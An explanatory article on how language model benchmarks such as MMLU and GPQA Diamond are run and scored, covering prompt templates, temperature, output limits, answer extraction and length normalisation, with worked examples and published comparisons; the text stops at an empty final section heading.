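# How standardised benchmarks measure language model capability

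## What a standardised benchmark is and how a score is produced

A benchmark is a standardised test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks, a way of marking the answers, and a rule that turns the marks into a score. Researchers give every model the same test and list the scores in a ranking, or leaderboard. Companies quote their scores when they release a model, and customers and governments use the scores to compare models.

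The method is older than language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces it through a speech recognition test that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 1987, and through ImageNet, an image classification contest that a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012. Written standards for running such tests are much newer. NIST, the US standards agency, published a first draft in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its glossary defines a test item, or item, as one question or problem, and a trial as one attempt at an item. An evaluation is automated if no person judges whether each answer is correct.

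### Why the questions are fixed

A standardised benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a difference in scores can't be the result of one model getting easier questions than another. It also lets researchers test a new model next year and compare its result with this year's.

The items must also stay out of the model's training data. A model that has processed a question together with its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the traditional arrangement, in which researchers split their data in two, developers use the training part however they like, and only the test part determines the ranking. Language model developers now train on huge collections of web text, so a modern benchmark usually supplies only the test part, and whoever runs the test cannot control what the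 model was trained on.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each with its own number. A token can be a single character, a fragment such as "ity", or a whole word. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, explains in its guidebook that fragments work better than whole words because related words such as "similar", "similarity" and "dissimilar" share a piece, which preserves the connection between them.

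Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit.

Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.70 of being C, 0.20 of being B, 0.06 of being D and 0.04 of being A. (A real model would spread a little probability over the rest of its vocabulary too.) The software can always take the likeliest token, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. A setting called temperature, written T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw:

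adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the probability of C rises to about 0.92 and that of B falls to about 0.07. At T = 2 they move closer together, to about 0.48 and 0.26. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. NAAIMES warns that a model's outputs still vary between runs at temperature zero, for instance because a provider processes several users' requests in one batch.

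An answer longer than one token has a probability too: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. Such products soon become tiny, so evaluation software works with their logarithms, or log-probabilities, which it can add. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the sum for a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens:

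log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, its probability is 0.2 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the answer is more likely.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How testers present a question depends on how the developer trained the model. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given only an exam question, it may well produce another one, since that is what tends to come next on an exam paper. Testers therefore place a few solved questions before the real one, so that the natural continuation is an answer, a method called few-shot prompting. Five solved questions became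 standard for MMLU, a benchmark described below.

An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with good replies, and often on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. It answers a question directly, so the tester can leave out the examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. The testing software also has to put the input in the chat template the model was trained with, a layout with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

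Training leads reasoning models to write out long working before the final answer. Many have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much working they may produce. The testing software usually reads only the text after the working.

Open Evals dates the spread of chat models to 2023 and of reasoning models to 2025. Prompts changed as these models spread, and by early 2025 nearly everyone used zero-shot prompting, according to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models. Prompts now rarely include worked examples, except with base models.

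### One question from item to leaderboard

An evaluation harness is software that runs benchmarks. Well-known harnesses include lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. In lm-eval, each benchmark is a small package containing a source of items, a prompt template, the type of request to send to the model, and rules for processing the outputs and computing the score.

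One item in the benchmark's data file has a question, four options and a key, which gives the correct option as C. The model must choose what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas in a rigid, sealed container when a heater raises its temperature from 300 K to 600 K.

**The prompt.** The harness inserts the item into a prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds every question in the benchmark. For a base model the result could look like this:

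> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about physics.
>
> A rigid, sealed container holds an ideal gas. A heater raises the temperature of the gas from 300 K to 600 K. What happens to the pressure?
>
> (A) It halves.
> (B) It stays the same.
> (C) It doubles.
> (D) It quadruples.
>
> Answer:

The opening line and the final word come from the MMLU template in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). In a few-shot prompt, solved questions in the same layout would go between the opening line and the new question. A template for an instruction-tuned model also specifies the form of the reply. For example, the *GPQA* template in Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, calls for a reply consisting of "ANSWER:" and a letter.

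The harness can get an answer from the model in two ways. The simplest form of log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D after "Answer:" and takes the highest, which is C in the example above. Alternatively, the harness can let the model write a response, then search the text for a pattern and extract the letter. For example, the model might write that pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature at constant volume, followed by "ANSWER: C".

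The harness compares the model's letter with the answer key and gives this trial a mark of 1 because they match. Any other letter would earn 0. When the model samples its answer, the result of a single trial depends partly on chance. At temperature 1, the model in the example would pick C only about seven times in ten. Testers therefore often run each item several times and average the marks. Inspect Evals runs every GPQA Diamond question four times by default. If the model gets the gas question right in three of the four trials, the item contributes 0.75.

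The harness adds up the marks for all the items and divides by the number of items. On a benchmark of 198 items, a total of 151.5 gives an accuracy of 76.5%. If a benchmark covers several subjects, the score depends on whether the harness pools all the questions or averages the subject scores. If a model correctly answers 90 of 100 biology questions and 300 of 500 law questions, pooling gives 390 out of 600, or 65%. Averaging the two subject scores, 90% and 60%, gives 75%. Biderman and colleagues point out that the pooled figure is the correct one for MMLU.

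A leaderboard is a table that ranks the model's score against those of other models. If two other models scored 81.0% and 74.2%, the model with 76.5% ranks second.

### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

MMLU, which stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects. These range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and the paper sorts them into humanities, social science, science and mathematics, and a remainder that includes medicine and business. Several fields appear at more than one level: high school psychology draws on questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, professional psychology on practice questions for the exam that psychologists sit to practise. Students collected all the questions by hand from free online sources, among them practice material for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination,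 a test for admission to graduate school. One of the easier items asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. (The answer is 76.)

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 15,908 questions. They set aside five in each subject as worked examples for few-shot prompts, and 1,540 more for choosing settings. The rest form the test set, with at least 100 questions per subject. The test set has 14,079 questions according to the paper, but 14,042 according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article.

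David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a smaller and much harder benchmark, in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would help little. To check this, the designers gave the questions to skilled people from outside the field, who got 34% right with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

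GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 questions from GPQA. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. This favours questions that have a defensible answer and require training in the subject. On both MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a model that guesses at random among the four options will average 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there rather than at zero.

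### Kinds of leaderboard

Developers publish their own tables of benchmark scores in release announcements and technical reports. They run the benchmarks on their new model, with prompts and settings they choose, and list its scores next to those of earlier models and competitors.

Independent organisations rerun the tests themselves. The research group Epoch AI launched its Benchmarking Hub with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and the hardest questions from a mathematics set called MATH, and it evaluates leading models on both. It has also compared its GPQA Diamond results with the figures that developers reported. In its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists each model's accuracy, its cost per question and how much text it produced.

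Some leaderboards rank models by a composite index, a single number computed from several benchmarks. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is one of these.

On a voting site such as Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types in any request, reads replies from two models and votes for the better one. The site computes a rating for each model from the votes. Because it has no answer key or fixed set of questions, a voting site is not a standardised benchmark in the strict sense, though its rankings often appear alongside benchmark scores.

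### Static benchmarks, long-horizon tasks and hidden rules

MMLU and GPQA Diamond are static benchmarks, which means that their items are fixed. The model gets each item in a single prompt that states the full task, and it answers without feedback. The gas question is a typical item.

A long-horizon task evaluation gives the model tools and a task that would take a person hours or days, with many steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, the model might receive the source code of an online shop and a complaint that the shop charges some customers twice. It has to find and fix the fault so that the program passes tests the model hasn't seen. Software called a scaffold runs the model's commands, returns the results and keeps track of the work so far. Some evaluators report the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually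 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

In a hidden-rule test, the instructions leave out the rules or the goal, and the model must discover them from examples or by acting. An item might show a grid of coloured squares and four unlabelled buttons. Each press changes the grid in some regular way, and the model has to find out what the buttons do and which arrangement completes the level. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments, is one such test.

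## How prompts and test settings change the score

Two organisations can test the same model on the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions under different conditions. The benchmark supplies the questions and answer key, but the tester chooses the wording around each question, the maximum response length, how much reasoning the model may do, and often which company's computers run it. Some of these choices have changed scores by more than the gap between rival models.

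### The parts of a prompt template

A prompt template has up to five parts besides the question and its options. The system message comes first and holds instructions for the whole conversation. Testers use it to give the model a role or leave it empty. The instruction comes next and sets the task, followed by any worked examples. The fourth part is a request for the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The last part specifies the answer format, so that the harness can find the answer.

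Asking a model to show its working can change its score a great deal, because the model can use each intermediate result it writes down in the next step. If the template requires an answer letter immediately, the model has no written steps to use. Reasoning models write out their working anyway. Very small models may do worse when asked to show their working. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with image-processing models on cognitive tasks, and found that the request lowered vocabulary scores by 23.5 points for models with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

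Epoch AI quotes the GPQA Diamond templates from four public evaluation programs, and no two are alike:

| Program | System message | Instruction | Request for working | Answer format | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | None | "What is the correct answer to this question:" | "Let's think step by step:" | None | 0 for models behind an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Depends on the model | "Answer the following multiple choice question." | "Think step by step before answering." | Last line has "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
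| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | None | None; the question comes first | None | Final answer as A, B, C or D | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | As in simple-evals | None | As in simple-evals | 0.5 |

The prompt varies even within simple-evals. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the same one-line system message as in openbench, two Claude models get a much longer one, and reasoning models get none. Despite these differences, the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report match those from independent runs, according to Epoch AI. A few years ago, much smaller differences in a prompt template could determine a result.

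### Sensitivity to format and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied prompt changes that don't affect meaning. They wrote rules that generate many formats from the same words by varying punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering. They applied these formats to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. For each task they calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

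With ten random prompt formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest spread with LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. A search through 320 formats found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, and a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2 for GPT-3.5. On a task that asked which type of stereotype a short passage contained, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

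These effects don't cancel out when every model gets the same format, because a format that helps one model may hurt another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, switching to a second format reversed the lead by at least two points about 14% of the time. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect with small changes of wording. In one task, models had to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the prompt raised the score of Google's Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81%, but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%.

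A model may score low under some templates because the marking software doesn't recognise the form of its correct answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 templates, and compared the usual rigid marking with a language model that judged whether each response matched the key. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes no answer. Under this method, the scores of Google's Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and the judge marked them, the standard deviation was half a point.

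Rankings also became steadier across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation over all pairs of templates for the same four open models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
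| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rigid marker could already recognise equivalent expressions, and both methods gave a correlation of 0.96.

This is good evidence that the older studies overstated the problem, since Sclar and colleagues also relied on probability ranking and exact matching. Some of the problem remains, though, because a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond means that the order of the four models often changed. People also marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. Its average score stayed almost constant, but only 52% of the questions were marked the same way every time. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the model always took its likeliest token.

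Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that changing the prompt could sharply lower the measured accuracy of small open models. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scoring software looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, and changing only the software restored most of the lost accuracy. A second drop was harder to attribute to the software. When they moved the instruction away from the text in news topic classification and single-sentence sentiment classification, all five models in the main comparison lost 6 to 47 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model could treat a lone sentence without an adjacent instruction as something to classify or something to continue, but they didn't test this. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same move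 changed accuracy by no more than about six points in either direction.

Stronger models' scores change much less with the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using three prompts. The first contained little more than the question, the second gave the model the role of an expert instructor and a procedure to follow, and the third told the model to answer with only a letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this close to the maximum have little room to improve, but two small models that scored around 57% and 63% showed no significant difference either.

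Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, so chance could account for the whole difference.

Individual answers may change even when average accuracy does not. In *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, rewording the problems barely affected average accuracy, but some models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than their accuracy on either version alone would suggest. The newest models were more consistent. Rewriting the answer options changes a test more, because it alters the item itself. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options lowered the accuracy of three small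 models on easy science questions by about 12% or 13%, and leading models were sensitive to such changes too. So there is stronger evidence that current models are robust to changes in the prompt template than to changes in the phrasing of the questions.

### Temperature, output limits and reasoning effort

For reasoning models, settings outside the prompt often deserve more attention than the prompt's wording. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the settings for its current index, which include a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value.

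The output limit is the maximum number of tokens in a response, including any working. If a model reaches the limit before it states an answer, there is no answer to mark and the harness normally gives the response zero. A low limit therefore lowers the scores of models that produce long working, especially on hard questions, where they tend to write most. According to Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss model needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for a proper GPQA Diamond run. Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens and gives each reasoning model the maximum its developer permits.

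The reasoning effort setting influences how much of that allowance a model uses. Ku found that GPT-5 answered 98.8% of the 1,037 LSAT questions correctly with reasoning on and 95.5% with it off, or about 12 errors against 47. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% with reasoning and 95.4% without, and nearly all of its gain came from the logical reasoning questions. A leaderboard entry labelled only "GPT-5" could refer to either GPT-5 result, which is why Artificial Analysis puts the effort setting next to the name, as in "GPT-5.5 (medium)".

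Higher effort also costs more, because providers charge for the tokens in the model's working. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens, and a model writes 500 tokens per question at low effort and 10,000 at high effort. Each question then costs half a cent at low effort and ten cents at high effort. Four runs of GPQA Diamond, or 792 responses, cost about $4 at low effort and $79 at high effort. If the model scores 80% at high effort and a rival scores 78% for half a cent per question, the model will rank first on a leaderboard. But a customer who can spend only one cent per question would have to run it at low effort and couldn't tell from the 80% whether it would still beat the rival, so scores should be reported with their effort setting and cost.

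### The company serving the model

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, any company with suitable computers can sell access to the model, and in principle every provider offers the same one. Epoch AI tested whether scores differed between providers by running several open models from 2025 on GPQA Diamond, with everything else unchanged. It averaged four runs for each pairing of model and provider. Scores depended on the provider for every model, although the size of the effect varied.

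Most of the causes had little to do with the model's knowledge of science:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time.
- Some returned empty or truncated responses, even though the model hadn't reached the output limit.
- Some imposed a lower output limit than they advertised.
- A few responses took longer than the ten minutes allowed.
- Occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens.

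When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a broker that forwards requests to many providers, the reasoning effort setting was lost on the way, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

In its comparison, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed, so the scores reflect both the model's accuracy and the service's reliability. For its own leaderboard, it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, reviews any remaining failures by hand, and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted.

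The API format used to query a model can also change its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, in which a second model plays a user, between its own API format and the common one that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer format. On tasks with tools, scores also vary widely with the choice of scaffold. Bugs in how providers serve a model are common in the weeks after its release, when testers most want results. Epoch AI found that providers served the then new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

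### One prompt for all models or the best for each

Since models respond differently to the same prompt, a tester has to decide what a fair comparison is. The obvious choice is to give every model the same standard prompt, as Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* did. *OLMES* (2024) proposed a documented standard for further choices, such as the number and source of the worked examples.

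Developers had compared scores obtained with different prompting methods, which was a good reason to want a standard. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's 90.04% on MMLU with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from a method that samples many worked answers and takes a vote if enough of them agree, while GPT-4's came from ordinary prompting with five examples. When prompted the same way as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4's score.

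*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes that case and reports a rerun of MMLU on 25 models. Every model received the same five worked examples per subject and had to answer with a letter. Many results were close to the developers' figures, but the differences reached 5.0 points. Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% instead of the reported 78.5%, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of 86.4%. All eight closed models in the table scored at least 1.4 points lower than their developers had reported. Among the 17 open models, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.8.

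The pattern has several possible explanations. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that raised their scores. OpenAI and Google had also tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't use. The HELM prompt may have worked poorly for some models. Mai and Liang couldn't use identical wording for every model, because the API for Claude 2 rejected the original prompt and Claude 3 responded in full sentences until they added an instruction to give only a letter.

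*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's standard prompt, which does not ask models to show their working, with four alternatives on six models and seven benchmarks. Two of the alternatives used software that searches for good instructions and worked examples on separate training questions. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by 6% on average, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes were small enough to be chance. A larger one was on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. With the standard prompt, the reasoning model o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. With the best prompts, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude scored 35.3%.

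Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced nearly all of the average gain. It raised the average score from 60.5% with the standard prompt to 66.2%, and the automatic search added only another 0.1 points. The standard prompt had mainly lowered the scores of models that don't reason unless asked. Overall, o3 Mini gained 2.3 points from its best prompt, compared with 12.6 for the small open model Qwen3 4B.

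Giving each model its best prompt has problems too. The result depends on how hard someone searched, and a developer has more reason to search on behalf of its own model than a competitor's. The search also needs separate questions, since picking the best of many prompts on the test questions themselves would favour lucky ones. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the score is for. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, many with more than a hundred versions of the instruction, and defined three measures:

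best = highest accuracy over all prompts

average = mean accuracy over all prompts

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

The best score suits a company building a single application, which can find a good prompt and keep using it. The average suits developers who want to show how a new model performs across different phrasings of a request. The combined score suits services with many uses, which need high peak performance and little variation. On a rhyming task, for example, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a best score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get a combined score of 0.57, despite its lower best score. On most of the tasks tested, the top three models under the original instruction weren't the top three by best or by average score.

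An average still depends on which prompts go into it, and running every prompt multiplies the cost of the test. At the ten cents per question assumed earlier, a single run of GPQA Diamond costs about $20, and a run with each of 100 templates costs nearly $2,000. A cheaper compromise, from *LEVANTE-bench*, is to try several prompts in advance and adopt the one under which the worst-performing model does best. The choice needs care because, in the trial, a system message that assigned the role of an expert raised one model's score on visual puzzles by 12.7 points and lowered that of a smaller model from the same family by 20.3.

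Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates, which include no worked examples. It keeps the prompting consistent across models but adapts the temperature and output limit to each one. This is sensible for current reasoning models, because template wording now makes little difference to their scores on short-answer questions, while an output limit that is too low can cut off an answer.

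## How multiple-choice answers are read from a model

A test harness determines which option a model chose either by comparing the log-likelihoods of the options or by extracting a letter from the model's written response. In 2023, a difference in this step reversed the ranking of two leading open models on MMLU.

### Comparing probabilities

In log-likelihood scoring, the score of an option a after the prompt x is log P(a | x), the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The model processes the prompt and the option together, as if it had already produced the option, and the software reads off the probability of each token. The method involves no random sampling, so repeated runs normally give the same result.

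A harness can present the options in two forms. In the lettered form, the prompt lists all the options and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters. In the completion form, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness inserts the full text of each option as the answer. The model never receives the options together, so this form can't handle an option such as "none of the above". According to *OLMES*, the completion form came into use with GPT-3 in 2020, because that model did much better when it could continue a text.

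### Correcting for length

All the letters are one token long, but the texts of the options differ in length. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so short options have an advantage. EleutherAI, the non-profit research lab that created lm-eval, lists four ways to score an option:

- unnormalised: log P(a | x)
- per token: log P(a | x) ÷ number of tokens in a
- per byte: log P(a | x) ÷ number of bytes in a (in plain English text, one character takes one byte)
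- corrected for the option's own likelihood: log P(a | x) − log P(a), where the second term leaves out the question

Suppose the question is what plants take in from the air to make sugar, and a model produces these invented figures:

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Unnormalised | Per token | Per byte | Without the question | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 1 | 6 | **−2.0** | −2.00 | −0.33 | −8.0 | 6.0 |
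| carbon dioxide | 2 | 14 | −2.8 | −1.40 | **−0.20** | −10.6 | **7.8** |
| chlorophyll | 4 | 11 | −4.4 | **−1.10** | −0.40 | −11.0 | 6.6 |

The short, wrong answer "oxygen" has the highest unnormalised score. "Chlorophyll", also wrong, has the highest per-token score. A tokeniser may cut that word into four fragments, and once the first is in place the others are almost certain, which raises the average. With a tokeniser that needed only two fragments, the same log-probability would give −2.20 per token and "carbon dioxide" would win. EleutherAI kept per-token scores out of lm-eval because two models with different tokenisers could assign identical probabilities to every text and still get different scores. Dividing by bytes avoids this problem and gives the right answer here, as does the last method, which measures how much the question raises the probability of each option. The question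 makes "carbon dioxide" about 2,400 times likelier and "oxygen" about 400 times likelier. This method requires an extra run of the model.

No method is best on every benchmark. *OLMES* compared all four on 15 base models and ten benchmarks, dividing by characters instead of bytes. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, dividing by characters gave every model its highest score. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, correcting for the option's own likelihood did so. That correction helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". On yes-or-no benchmarks, dividing by characters slightly favours "yes" because it is one character longer than "no".

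### Extracting a letter from written text

Many companies don't release log-probabilities through their APIs, so outsiders can only test those models on the text they generate. Log-likelihood scoring also doesn't let a reasoning model work through a question before answering. In both cases, the harness has to search the generated text for the answer with a regular expression, a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a capital letter in brackets.

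Written responses are closer to how people use the models, but the software that extracts answers from them can miss a correct one, as it did in Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests. Lambert calls extraction brittle, partly because training data differs in how it presents answers. One popular mathematics collection puts final answers in a box, while another introduces them with "The answer is". A model trained on the first may solve a problem but give the answer in a format the software doesn't recognise. Biderman and colleagues warn that extraction code written around one format favours models that use it, so they want testers to publish that code along with the scores.

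The two methods can also give different answers for the same model. If the model's response would begin with a word like "The", the harness is ranking four letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point, and the top-ranked letter may not be the one it would eventually give. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which reordering the options changed the written answers less than the top-ranked letters in cases where the two disagreed.

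### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used lm-eval to rank open models on four benchmarks, including MMLU. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face looked for the cause by running eight models through three implementations of MMLU: the original code from the benchmark's designers (which Meta had adapted), Stanford's HELM, and the January 2023 version of lm-eval.

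| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code and 6.6 points higher with HELM, but 3.9 points lower with lm-eval. Falcon-40B ranked third of the eight models with the original code and with HELM, and first with lm-eval.

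All three implementations used the same questions and five worked examples, and all listed the options with letters. The prompts differed a little. HELM and lm-eval put "Question:" before the question, while lm-eval also added "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject. The larger difference was in what each implementation compared:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
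- HELM had the model generate its likeliest next token and checked whether it was the correct letter.
- lm-eval compared the probabilities of whole answers, each a letter followed by the text of the option.

The original method is more lenient than HELM's. In Hugging Face's illustration, the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", which isn't one of the options. HELM would mark this wrong, but the original code marks it right if the correct letter is the most likely of the four. This made little difference in practice, since the two methods' columns never differ by more than 2.4 points, while the third method changed LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points.

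Hugging Face's comparison couldn't separate the effect of this step from that of small differences in the prompts, but a later experiment by Biderman and colleagues could. They kept the MMLU prompt fixed, without worked examples, and changed only whether the harness compared the letters or the text of the options. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with text, while the weaker Falcon-7B scored 25.4% with letters and 29.1% with text. So the way answers are read can change a score by about 10 percentage points, and which method gives the higher score depends on the model.

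The volunteers who maintained lm-eval rewrote its MMLU test to follow the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard.

### Lettered or completed: the OLMES standard

Three models at the bottom of the leaderboard table score 25% to 28% with letters, about the same as random guessing, but 33% to 35% with whole answers. They had learned some of the subject matter but not how to connect an option with its letter. Biderman and colleagues found an extreme case on ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the completion form and 26.5% in the lettered form.

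A strong model, by contrast, scores higher with letters. *OLMES* reports 93.7% for Llama-3-70B on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with completions. Scores from both formats had been published under the same benchmark name. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, Meta reported 78.6% and the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2%, both with 25 worked examples, because Meta used letters and the leaderboard used completions.

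Models learn to answer by letter during training. *OLMES* reports that a seven-billion-parameter model's lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens. Until then, only its score on the completion form improved. That score later levelled off while the lettered score kept rising.

The standard therefore runs every model both ways and reports the higher score. It fixes the length correction for each benchmark and supplies five hand-picked worked examples whose correct answers are spread across the letters, rather than being, say, four As and one B. It also puts a space before each letter in the list of options, because many tokenisers assign different numbers to the same letter at the start of a line and after "Answer:".

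Taking the higher score prevents a model from failing only because of the format and lets one table cover a wide range of models, but neighbouring rows may then report results from different formats. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B's 49.7% is a completion score, while Llama-2-13B's 67.3% is a lettered one. Part of that gap reflects Llama-2-13B's ability to handle lettered options. *OLMES* marks which format produced each score, and readers need this information to compare models.

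### Where log-likelihood scoring remains in use

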